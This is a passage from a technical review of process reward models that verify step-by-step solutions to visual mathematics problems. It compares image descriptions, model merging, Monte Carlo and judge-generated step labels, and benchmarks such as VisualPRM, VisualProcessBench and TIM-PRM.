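How much an image description helps a PRM depends on whether the description and the solution contain different mistakes. Suppose the generator reads the radius correctly in 80 of 100 solutions, a separate model describes it correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A PRM that checks each solution against the description will catch 18 of the 20 misreadings and wrongly reject 8 of the 80 correct readings, so it will be 90% accurate. But if the generator writes the description itself and repeats its own mistakes, the two will always match. The PRM will then catch no misreadings, and its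 accuracy will be 80%, the same as without a description.

A description also has to contain the information from the image that the solution steps rely on. Text versions of the MathVista problems preserve much of this information. *MultiMath* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model scored 45.7% on them from text alone, compared with 50.0% when it had the images.

Pictures of everyday scenes are much harder to put into words. *GSM8K-V* (2025) turns grade-school word problems into pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 94.1% of the problems as text and 21.9% as pictures, while people solved 91.2% of the picture versions. Given only the text that a character-recognition program extracted from the pictures, the model solved about 10%. Such a program can transcribe the price on a sign, but it doesn't record how many apples are on the table. But *VisTIRA* (2026) found that extracted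 text could work better than the image when the image simply showed a mathematics problem.

It may matter little whether a model receives legible printed text as text or as an image. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) gave models the same facts as text and as images of that text, with up to 48 facts on a page. The leading models retrieved the facts equally well from both. Li and Shi limit this finding to legible statements and exclude diagrams and two-dimensional layouts, which a geometry verifier would need to read.

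Li and Shi also asked models to review long recordings and papers, either directly or from a transcript the models wrote first. Working from the transcript alone reduced unsupported claims for 18 of 21 sources. But without the original, the models sometimes added details from memory, such as the year and report number of a citation that the paper gave only by name. A verifier working from a description could make the same mistake by assuming the usual measurements for a familiar geometry problem when the description omits them.

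Giving the verifier both the image and the description is also risky. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the evidence 2.5 times as often when it came as an image of a passage as when it came as plain text. When an image and a text contradicted each other, 8 of the 13 models on that dataset switched their overall preference if the order was reversed, mostly favouring whichever came last. The tests used factual questions rather than solution steps, but a verifier given a correct figure and a wrong description faces a similar conflict.

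A description can also be tailored to what the solution needs. In *SeeingEye* (2025), a text-only model can query the vision model for specific missing labels or relations before answering. The method in *Grounding the Score* (2026) lists the visual facts that each step relies on and compares them with structured evidence extracted from the image. A step's score depends partly on how well the two agree. Both methods reduce the risk of omissions, but they still depend on a vision model reading the figure correctly.

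### Merging a text reward model into a vision-language model

A different approach combines the weights of two models without further training. It works only if both models started from the same base model, so that corresponding weights have similar roles. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) merges Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct with text reward models that also derive from Llama-3.1-8B. The main results use Tulu-2.5-RM as the reward model. The merge combines the layers that both models have, and keeps the vision-language model's image-processing parts and the reward model's output layer, which produces the score.

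Let θ₀ be the weights of those layers in the base model, θ_V those in the vision-language model and θ_R those in the reward model. Weighted averaging sets

θ = λθ_V + (1 − λ)θ_R

while task arithmetic adds up what each model learned after leaving the base:

θ = θ₀ + λ(θ_V − θ₀) + λ(θ_R − θ₀)

The paper's formula leaves out the first θ₀, the base weight, which must be a mistake. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in the vision-language model and 0.45 in the reward model, task arithmetic with λ = 1 gives 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.55. Without the base weight it would give 0.05, far from the weight in any of the three models.

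Two further methods, TIES and DARE, discard some of the changes before adding them, to reduce interference. TIES also settles cases where the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, and DARE scales up the changes it keeps. In both,

θ = θ₀ + λf(θ_V − θ₀, d) + λf(θ_R − θ₀, d)

where f does the trimming and d is the share of changes that remain.

Li and colleagues tested the merged models on VL-RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses to a question about an image. They also had the models pick the best of eight answers on TextVQA, which involves reading text in photographs, and on MMMU-Pro, which has questions from many university subjects. In the "vision" version of MMMU-Pro, the question is inside the image. All scores are percentages.

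| Method | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro standard | MMMU-Pro vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Vision-language model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| Text reward model with description | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| Weighted averaging | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 | 22.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 31.0 | 22.7 |
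| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 29.1 | 22.6 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4 | 57.3 | 31.6 | 22.0 |

On VL-RewardBench, the best merged model beat the text reward model by 20.8 points and the vision-language model by 16.8. However, both of those models did worse than random choice, and the merged model beat random choice by less than 10 points. On MMMU-Pro, the gains from merging were small, and the description method beat every merged model in the vision version.

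Most of the improvement on VL-RewardBench came from spotting statements that didn't match the image. On these hallucination tasks, accuracy rose from 31.4% with the text reward model to 61.7% with the best merged model, but only from 54.1% to 61.0% on reasoning tasks. This is roughly what we would expect, since the text reward model couldn't see the image but could already judge much of the reasoning.

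The merged models did use the images. Without them, the best one fell from 59.7% to 44.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 58.8% to 36.2% on TextVQA. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, though, all five merged models did slightly better without the image. Li and colleagues suggest that judging those answers depends more on whether the text is coherent.

Li and colleagues' results support the idea that merging can let a text-trained scorer use visual information, but they didn't test a PRM. Merging could shift all the scores together, which would leave a preference model's rankings unchanged but could change which steps pass a PRM's threshold. Someone merging a PRM would therefore probably have to reset the threshold using labelled visual steps. The best merging settings also varied between benchmarks, which makes a labelled validation set even more important.

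### Moving mathematical reasoning between models

Other merging studies transfer the ability to solve problems, which is closer to what a PRM needs than a preference for good responses. *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) merged math-trained language models into vision-language models. In the main experiments, the vision-language model contributed 90% of the change from the base weights and the math model contributed 10%.

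With LLaVA-NeXT-8B and the mathematics model Dart-Uniform, accuracy rose by 6.1 points on text-dominant MathVerse problems but by only 1.4 on vision-only ones. On MathVista, it rose by 2.9 points on mathematical questions and fell by 1.9 on general ones. InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, lost 0.2 points on text-dominant MathVerse problems and gained 3.3 on vision-only ones. Perhaps the larger model's perception was already good enough for better reasoning to help, even when the question was inside the image.

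Chen and colleagues also disabled parts of the LLaVA model to see which abilities got worse. Perception depended mostly on the early layers and mathematical reasoning on the middle and late ones. After merging, all the layers contributed to reasoning, while perception still depended mostly on the early ones. If PRMs behave the same way, merging in a text-trained PRM could change mainly the later layers and leave the early ones intact. That might preserve the model's ability to read figures, but it wouldn't teach the PRM to compare a figure with a step.

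More selective transfer has produced larger gains. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) started with language models trained by reinforcement learning on text-only mathematics. They subtracted the weights before this training from the weights after it to get the change in each weight matrix. They kept only the strongest direction of each change, found by singular value decomposition, and scaled it up to the size of the whole change. They then merged the result into a vision-language model.

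On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.0% before merging, 76.7% after merging the full change, and 81.0% after merging only its strongest direction. Random directions of the same size averaged 74.1%, so the gain depended on which direction was merged. Selective merging beat full merging in 12 of 15 comparisons across three models and five benchmarks. The same subtraction would isolate what step-label training adds to a language model, but Ji and colleagues transferred only problem-solving ability and did not test verifiers.

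### Training a vision-language model on text-only labels

A developer could also train a vision-language model on text-only step labels such as PRM800K, then use it on problems with images. The closest example among preference reward models is *MSRL* (2026), which first trains on about a million labelled text-only preference examples with the image-processing parts frozen. It then uses image captions, and finally real images. This order makes sense because text preferences are far more plentiful than visual ones.

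Ending a PRM's training after the text stage would be risky, because labels that depend only on text don't train the model to check steps against an image. The model may still be able to read from an image that a radius is 2 cm, but it hasn't been trained to lower the score of a step that gives the radius as 3 cm.

Adding images to the training data may not be enough either. *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained vision-language models on mathematics with the images shuffled, so that problems had the wrong figures, and performance fell only slightly. Those models solved problems rather than verifying steps, but a PRM could also learn to rely on the text if the text alone predicted most of its labels. To prevent this, its training data would need pairs like the two circles, in which the words are identical and only the figure determines the label.

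## Training verifiers on visual solutions

Even a verifier that receives the image needs labelled steps from visual problems to learn that misreading the image is an error. People have labelled few such steps, and developers mostly generate the labels by sampling continuations or having a stronger model judge each step. VisualPRM is the usual baseline. Wang and colleagues (not the team behind PRM-multi) trained it on labels generated by sampling.

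### Two million sampled labels

The training set, VisualPRM400K, has about 400,000 solutions with 2 million steps. The questions cover mathematics, science, charts, documents and everyday photographs. Vision-language models from the InternVL2.5 family generated four solutions to each question. Wang and colleagues split every solution into at most 12 steps and sampled 16 continuations from each step, about 32 million in all. A step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer.

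This is Math-Shepherd's hard Monte Carlo label with 16 continuations instead of eight, which makes it more lenient. Suppose a generator recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time. All 16 continuations fail with probability 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44, so the rule labels the step correct 56% of the time. With eight continuations, the figure would be 34%.

A stricter rule makes the opposite mistake more often. On a hard problem, a generator might reach the right answer from a perfectly good step only 10% of the time:

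| Successes required | Wrong step (5% succeed) labelled correct | Good step (10% succeed) labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 16 | 56% | 19% |
| At least 3 of 16 | 4% | 79% |

One of the published training examples shows both problems. The task is to find the date in a letter. The solution begins with a statement that some steps will follow, which can hardly be wrong, yet only one of the 16 continuations from there succeeded. Requiring two successes would have marked that statement as an error. Even the lenient rule marks the final answer, "11/20", as incorrect, although that date appears in the letter. The reference answer probably has a different format.

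A lenient threshold worked slightly better. When Wang and colleagues counted a step as correct only if more than a quarter of its continuations succeeded, rather than at least one, accuracy with best-of-eight selection fell from 41.1% to 40.0% and macro F1 on human-labelled steps from 62.0 to 60.2.

They also tried labelling each step by whether it raised, lowered or maintained the success rate. This did much worse, with 37.4% accuracy and a macro F1 of 55.0. They blame noise in the labels, and 16 continuations are too few to measure a change. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a step, the two samples will contain different numbers of successes 86% of the time, and the step will be wrongly labelled as raising or lowering the rate.

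Training on steps after the first error made little difference. Including them gave 41.1% accuracy, and leaving them out, as Lightman and colleagues did for PRM800K, gave 40.6%.

### From plus signs to a chosen solution

VisualPRM has 8 billion parameters and checks a solution step by step in a conversation. The first message contains the image, the question and the first step, and the model must reply "+" or "−". Each later message adds one step. For the rectangle drawing with the misread label, the first message would include "The perimeter is 2 × (6 + 5) = 22 cm", and the correct reply would be "−".

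A step's score is the probability that the model gives to "+" as its reply. Wang and colleagues fill every reply slot with "+" in advance, so one pass scores the whole solution and the model doesn't have to generate the replies one at a time. However, the model then scores step 2 with a "+" already written after step 1, even if it would have replied "−" there. This could make it score steps that build on an error too highly.

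Averaging the step scores gave 41.1% accuracy, taking the minimum gave 40.4%, and taking the maximum gave only 35.9%. The maximum does worse because most solutions contain an early step that scores close to 1, regardless of how the later steps turn out.

A model that hasn't been trained to judge steps is a poor substitute for a trained verifier. When Wang and colleagues prompted InternVL2.5-78B to judge the steps, best-of-eight accuracy was 34.2%, barely above the 32.8% the generator achieved with a single solution. The judge gave most solutions similar scores, which were little help in choosing among them. A model about a tenth of that size did far better after training on step labels.

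### How much better than voting?

Wang and colleagues tested VisualPRM on seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. The other two are MMMU, which covers university subjects, and LogicVista, which tests logical reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent, then the gains on two benchmarks in percentage points.

| Generator | One solution | Best of 8 | Gain | Gain on MathVerse, vision-only | Gain on MMMU |
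|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 29.5 | 37.5 | +8.0 | +16.9 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 | +3.7 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 | +8.4 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9 | 45.8 | +8.9 | +15.1 | +3.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4 | 50.7 | +6.3 | +9.8 | +5.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 | +5.9 | +7.9 | +0.7 |

These gains are large, but they come from comparing eight solutions with one. Wang and colleagues also tested two fairer baselines, majority voting and an ORM, with two of the generators. They trained the ORM on nearly the same data as the PRM, but joined the steps together and gave each whole solution a single label.

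| Generator | N | Majority voting | ORM | VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8 | 38.8 | 39.7 | 41.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 128 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 8 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 32 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 128 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.4 |

With eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, voting alone provides 6.0 of the 8.4 points, and VisualPRM adds the other 2.4. With 128 solutions, VisualPRM's lead over voting grows to 3.1 points, and its lead over the ORM grows from 1.5 to 4.3 points. The ORM stops improving, probably because a bigger pool contains more wrong solutions that it overrates by chance. Step labels have a clearer advantage here than in the multilingual experiments, where an ORM often did about as well as a PRM.

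On DynaMath, however, voting beat VisualPRM at every number of solutions tested with InternVL2.5-8B, by 22.6% to 19.4% with 128 solutions. DynaMath presents each problem in several variants, and the reported score counts a problem as solved only if the generator gets all of them right. Voting is well suited to this test because it tends to settle on the same method for each variant. If a PRM overrates a wrong solution to even one variant, the whole problem can count as unsolved.

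The smallest gain, 3.7 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is also in some doubt because the paper has no voting result for that generator. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later reported a voting average of 45.9% on the seven benchmarks, compared with VisualPRM's published 45.1%. The two figures come from different samples, and the single-solution baseline in *Athena* was also about a point higher, so this is best read as a tie.

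### Human labels for visual steps

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* that evaluations of visual mathematics mostly check final answers. To test step judgments directly, Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench, which has 2,866 solutions with human labels on 26,950 steps. The questions come from MMMU and four mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QvQ-72B and InternVL2.5-78B generated the solutions, so most solutions come from outside the model family that produced VisualPRM's training data.

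Thirteen annotators with university degrees did the labelling in three days. They saw the image, the question and the reference answer, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The project cost about $1,400, or roughly five cents a step. Each annotator labelled nearly 700 steps a day, which left less than a minute per step, a short time to check a geometry argument against a figure. The researchers reviewed about a tenth of every batch and returned any batch in which they found mistakes.

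Unlike ProcessBench, the benchmark tests whether a verifier can find every error, not just the first. This suits models that correct themselves partway through a solution, because a correct step can follow a wrong one. Excluding neutral steps, the benchmark contains 16,585 correct steps and 7,691 incorrect ones.

| Verifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing, as published | 50.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 48.0 |
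| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted | 60.5 |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 62.3 |

The 50.0 for random guessing is nominal. Because there are about twice as many correct steps as incorrect ones, flipping a coin would score about 48, and approving every step would score about 41. InternVL2.5-8B scores 48.0 by approving nearly every step, with an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones.

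VisualPRM's score of 62.0 was on par with those of much larger commercial models from early 2025, and later PRMs have passed it. The score is still modest, since a verifier that caught 60% of the errors and wrongly rejected 25% of the correct steps would score about 67 on this mix of correct and incorrect steps. Yet VisualPRM improves best-of-eight selection considerably, because a verifier needs only a slight tendency to score correct solutions higher to be useful for choosing among them.

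### From visual training to text problems

Every example in VisualPRM400K has an image, so text-only problems test transfer from visual problems to text, the reverse of the previous section. The table gives accuracy with one solution, then with the solution VisualPRM scores highest out of eight. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Generator | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
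|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 / 94.5 | 75.5 / 81.6 | 36.4 / 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.9 / 96.1 | 83.1 / 85.4 | 49.5 / 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.8 / 96.5 | 83.1 / 85.2 | 49.0 / 55.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 81.9 / 82.9 | 56.8 / 66.2 | 29.3 / 34.3 |

Accuracy rises in every case, but the table again compares eight solutions with one. *Athena* reports voting results on MATH for two of these generators. Voting reached 79.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, 1.7 points below VisualPRM, and 86.0% with Qwen2.5-72B, 0.8 points above it. On GPQA Diamond, the 5-point gain with Qwen2.5-7B amounts to ten of the benchmark's 198 questions, and there is no voting result to compare it with.

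Nobody ran a text-only PRM on the same solutions, so we can't tell whether visual step labels are as good as text ones for training a verifier of visual solutions. A verifier trained on PRM800K or on Zhang and colleagues' filtered labels might have done better.

The result is also weak evidence that the visual labels taught the model any mathematics. InternVL2.5-8B, a model of the same size from the same laboratory, solves more than half of MATH-500 by itself, so a vision-language model of this kind can already solve many text mathematics problems before it is trained on step labels. Training on steps may mainly teach it to use that ability to mark steps "+" or "−". This could also explain the tie between English and German step labels.

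### Separating what the model sees from what it concludes

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced VL-PRM300K, a dataset that, unlike VisualPRM400K, distinguishes between misreading an image and reasoning badly about it. GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions per question, each with numbered steps that first described the image and then solved the problem. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged the perception and reasoning steps in order and stopped at the first error.

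The dataset has about 290,000 solutions and 1.32 million steps. The judge found an error in 77% of the solutions, and 86% of those errors were in perception steps. Monte Carlo estimates served only to filter out about 13,000 solutions that o4-mini had approved but sampling did not support.

RAVEN, a set of abstract puzzles in the style of an IQ test, accounts for 68% of the solutions and 88% of the errors. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, to be filled from eight candidates. o4-mini flagged a mistake in 97% of GPT-4.1's RAVEN solutions, though some of those could be o4-mini's own misreadings.

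PRMs trained on the judge's labels did better than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels alone at every threshold Ong and colleagues tried. The two labeling methods agreed on only about 20% of the solutions with errors. Sampling is probably a poor way to find perception errors, because each continuation has access to the image. If a step misreads a rectangle's length as 6 cm instead of 9 cm, one continuation in 16 might still read the length correctly and get the right answer, and the step would be labeled correct. A misreading that doesn't affect the answer would be even more likely to be missed.

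To test perception separately, Ong and colleagues built PerceptionProcessBench from PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles that come with accurate descriptions. They took 1,000 correct descriptions and had GPT-4.1 introduce one small mistake, such as a wrong colour or number, into a copy of each.

| Verifier | F1 on perception steps |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 56.3 |
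| 3B PRM without perception labels | 33.3 |
| 7B PRM without perception labels | 33.3 |
| 3B PRM with perception labels | 66.8 |
| 7B PRM with perception labels | 70.3 |

A score of 33.3 is exactly what a verifier gets by approving everything on a balanced test. Training without perception errors was therefore worse than no training, because it removed the base model's existing, if partial, ability to detect them. This happened because when every perception step in the training data is correct, the easiest thing for a PRM to learn is to approve all perception steps.

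The experiment has two weaknesses. Removing the solutions with perception errors also removes around 190,000 of the dataset's 224,000 negative examples, so the two kinds of PRM differ in the number of errors they were trained on as well as the type. The test puzzles also resemble RAVEN, with simple coloured shapes on a plain background, so the scores of 66.8 and 70.3 may not carry over to cluttered diagrams or photographs.

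### Gains on mathematics without mathematical training

VL-PRM300K contains almost no mathematics beyond CLEVR-Math, whose problems involve adding and subtracting coloured objects. Even so, the 7B PRM raised accuracy on MathVision, a benchmark of competition problems, by 2.0 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 8.5 points with Gemma3-27B. Ong and colleagues suggest that training on puzzles and general questions about images strengthens the verifier's logical reasoning.

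That may be true, but they give no voting result for MathVision, so some of the gain could come simply from having eight solutions. On MathVista, voting with Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.2%, while the PRM scored at most 71.2%. With the two Gemma models, the PRM beat voting by between one and two points.

The next table averages MathVista, MMMU, PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of algorithmic puzzles. All the PRM columns use the 7B model.

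| Generator | One solution | Majority voting | Guided search | Mean step score | Whole solution | Whole solution, no perception labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 55.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3 | 59.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 58.3 |

For whole-solution scoring, these figures come from the PRM trained on the full dataset. A second PRM was trained on a subset with equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions. The paper's headline results are slightly higher because they mostly use the better of the two PRMs on each benchmark.

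Perception labels added 2.5 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.1 with Gemma3-12B, but only 0.9 with Gemma3-27B and 0.5 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Ong and colleagues infer that larger generators make fewer perception errors, which leaves the verifier fewer to catch. For each of the three generators in the table, the PRM without these labels did worse than voting.

Ong and colleagues also reran VisualPRM on their own generators, and it helped less than its original results suggested. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, it gained 0.3 points, while Wang and colleagues had measured a gain of 2.5 for the same pair of models. One difference is that the generators in the rerun had to describe the image before reasoning, a format that VisualPRM's training data didn't follow. On MathVision with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, VisualPRM reached 27.6% and the new 7B PRM reached 26.2%, although Ong and colleagues write that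 VisualPRM's gains there don't surpass those of their models.

### Whole solutions or single steps

These PRMs worked best when Ong and colleagues had them score the entire solution as a single step, using the probability of "+" as the score. With all three generators in the table, this beat averaging the step scores. It also beat guided search, in which the PRM picked the best next step each time. On average over the four benchmarks, both stepwise methods did worse than majority voting.

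They think the PRM judges better when given the complete solution, and they found that averaged step scores let too many flawed solutions through. The averaging itself is a likely cause, since a mean can hide one bad step among several good ones. Taking the minimum would avoid this, but they report only the mean.

In the same tests, however, VisualPRM's whole-solution and averaged scores were usually within about a point of each other, so the advantage of whole-solution scoring may be specific to how Ong and colleagues trained their PRMs. For instance, their labels stop at the first error, whereas VisualPRM's continue to the end of the solution.

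*VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches across a wider range of tasks, using prompted models instead of trained verifiers. Seven vision-language models rated GPT-4o's solutions from 1 to 5, either step by step or on the final output alone. Output-level scoring was ahead by an average of only 0.3 points on four benchmarks of mathematics and formal reasoning, while step-level scoring was ahead by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs. One would expect the reverse if step scores were most useful for mathematics.

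On the two benchmarks where Tu and colleagues tried it, averaging the scores of the last two to four steps worked better than averaging the scores of all the steps, and beat using the final step's score alone by about half a point. The later steps depend on everything before them, while many of the earlier ones only restate the question.

The type of problem made more difference than the type of scoring:

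| MathVerse problems | GPT-4o, one solution | Output-level scoring | Step-level scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 58.9 | 62.2 | 62.0 |
| Visual-dominant | 51.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 |

On problems that depend mainly on the figure, having the judges choose among several solutions worked worse than taking a single one. The single solution came from greedy decoding, while the candidates were randomly sampled, which may have lowered their average quality and put the judges at a slight disadvantage. But the candidates for text-dominant problems were sampled too, and there the judges' choices beat the single solution. Access to the image evidently wasn't enough for these models to check solutions against it.

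Tu and colleagues then built a 600-question benchmark, ViLBench, from the questions on which step-level judges had most outperformed output-level ones. Because of this selection, the benchmark cannot show which approach is better in general. Even on these questions, step-level scoring led by only 0.3 to 3.0 points with three generators and tied with the fourth, OpenAI's o1, so much of the original difference was probably due to chance.

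They also trained their own 3-billion-parameter PRM, ViLPRM. It was trained on 73,560 steps, about 80% of them from mathematics problems, and a tree search gave each step a score between 0 and 1. ViLPRM averaged 31.5% on ViLBench, compared with 30.2% for the same base model without the training. An 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on more than ten times as much data scored 30.6%. With 600 questions, the 0.9-point gap between the two PRMs is about five answers, so it is hard to tell which is better.

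### Other ways to make the labels

Three further PRMs are mainly interesting for how their developers produced the step labels.

*MM-PRM* (2025) generates about 747,000 step labels from only 10,000 school mathematics problems. It finds the first error in a solution by binary search, starting at the middle. If continuations from there can still reach the correct answer, the first error must come later, and the search moves to the second half. Repeating this finds the error in a 12-step solution with about four checks instead of 12.

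The PRM trains on soft labels, the fraction of continuations that succeed. On a test set of 500 problems, averaging the step scores gave 43.0% accuracy with soft labels and 34.4% with hard labels, which followed the same rule as VisualPRM's. The generator alone scored 33.9%, so the PRM with hard labels improved accuracy by only 0.5 points.

Wang and colleagues compared only hard thresholds, not soft labels, so the two findings don't directly conflict. The reason the same rule worked for one PRM and failed for the other is less clear. The tree search in *MM-PRM* allows up to 1,000 continuations per problem, so a wrong step near the start of a solution may get far more than 16 continuations. If 5% of the continuations from a step succeed, the step would count as correct 92% of the time with 50 continuations.

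URSA, the training framework in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, combines two sources of labels. One uses the same halving search to find the first error in solutions that its own generator wrote. The other is the set of about 302,000 solutions with deliberately inserted misreadings. Dropping either source made the PRM worse. The figures are accuracy when the PRM chooses among 32 solutions:

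| Labels | MathVerse | MathVista geometry | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 55.0 | 87.2 | 35.1 |
| Without inserted misreadings | 53.9 | 83.2 | 34.5 |
| Without first-error search | 53.0 | 83.0 | 34.2 |
| Majority voting, no PRM | 50.7 | 85.4 | 33.1 |

The inserted misreadings help on all three benchmarks, most of all in geometry, where a PRM trained without them does worse than voting. The geometry subset has only about 200 problems, so that difference is around eight answers. Removing either source also shrinks the training set, so a fairer test would replace the misreadings with an equal number of other examples.

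Athena-PRM addresses the bias that comes from using one model to write the continuations. A strong model often recovers from a wrong step, and a weak one often fails after a correct step. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled continuations from both and kept only the labels on which the two agreed. In a check on 50 problems from PRM800K, labels matched human judgment 78.2% of the time with the weak model, 83.4% with the strong one, and 94.1% where the two agreed.

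With this filter, a PRM trained on 5,000 solutions did nearly as well as one trained on 300,000 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels. When choosing among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two PRMs scored 75.2% and 75.5% on MathVista, and both scored 46.4% on WeMath. Producing the smaller set took about 1/45 of the computing time.

Athena-PRM's 5,000 training solutions came on top of the roughly 600,000 already used to train the ORM it started from. Filtering explains only part of the result. With the same ORM as the starting point, 5,000 randomly chosen solutions gave 73.6% on MathVista and 5,000 filtered ones gave 74.8%. Giving extra weight to solutions with errors added the last 0.4 points. Training on the random 5,000 came within two points of training on 300,000, which is more evidence that step labels mostly bring out what the base model can already do.

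Athena-PRM beat voting by about three points on average with each of its three generators. However, its agreement filter has a weakness with images, because both models that write the continuations for its visual data belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family. If they tend to misread the same figures, they will agree on the wrong label, and the filter will keep it.

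## Catching misread images during verification

VisualPRM receives the image with every solution but still approves many steps that misdescribe it. In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled VisualPRM's wrong judgments on VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions to visual problems with human step labels, and sorted 57 of them by hand.

| What VisualPRM did | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
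| Approved a misreading of the image | 20 | 35% |
| Rejected a valid first step | 19 | 33% |
| Approved a wrong formula or fact | 8 | 14% |
| Rejected a valid final step | 6 | 11% |
| Other | 4 | 7% |

The two largest shares each have a standard error of about 6 points, so it isn't clear which of these failures is more common.

Only the first row describes a failure to use the image. Kuang and colleagues trace the 25 rejected first and final steps to Monte Carlo labels. The first step of a solution often just restates the question, so it is rarely wrong. But on a hard problem, all 16 continuations from that step may fail, and the step is then marked as wrong in VisualPRM's training data. A PRM trained on such labels learns to give low scores to the first steps of solutions to hard problems.

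The rejected final steps are harder to explain, because a final step that states the right answer should get a high Monte Carlo label. One possible cause is answers in an unexpected format, like the correct date marked as wrong in VisualPRM's training data.

Better labels could therefore fix many of the false rejections even if the verifier's vision doesn't improve. They might also help with the misreadings, since a model continuing from a wrong step can reread the image and recover. But a verifier that misreads the figure the same way as the generator needs evidence from another source.

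### Asking an open question

TIM-PRM gets that evidence by putting questions to a second model. Take the rectangle problem in which the generator misreads the length of 9 cm as 6 cm and writes that the perimeter is 2 × (6 + 5) = 22 cm. The verifier handles the step in four stages:

1. It writes a plan, which notes that the step depends on two lengths in the figure.
2. It sends a question such as "What lengths are marked on the rectangle?" to a vision-language model that receives the image but not the solution.
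3. It compares the answer, 9 cm and 5 cm, with the lengths in the step.
4. It labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect.

The question omits the number 6 because vision-language models tend to agree with statements in their input, a tendency called sycophancy. Asking "Is the length 6 cm?" makes "yes" more likely whatever the image shows. To answer the open question, the model has to read the length from the figure.

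An open question can expose a misreading even when the answer is wrong, as long as the answer differs from the generator's reading. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 30% of leading questions that state a false reading. When asked openly, it misreads 10% of labels, and a third of those misreadings match the generator's. Leading questions would then miss 30% of the generator's misreadings, and open questions about 3%. But the answers to open questions would also contradict 10% of the generator's correct readings.

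Kuang and colleagues didn't compare open questions with leading ones, or the full system with one that asks no questions. Their other results suggest that the questions are only part of the reason for its performance. These are the scores on VisualProcessBench for the same Qwen3-VL models before and after training:

| Model | Macro F1, prompted | Macro F1, trained | First-error F1, prompted | First-error F1, trained |
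|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 51.1 | 60.3 | 6.0 | 23.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 61.1 | 61.7 | 17.2 | 26.4 |

At 8 billion parameters, training raised macro F1 by only 0.6 points. It helped much more with finding the first error in a solution, where VisualPRM scored 9.9.

The training data came from a 30-billion-parameter model, which wrote out the four stages for about 20,000 solutions. Kuang and colleagues kept the roughly 13,000 on which its verdicts agreed with the Monte Carlo labels. Correct steps dominated this set, so they gave solutions containing an error a weight w in the loss:

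L = −E₊[log P(τ)] − w · E₋[log P(τ)]

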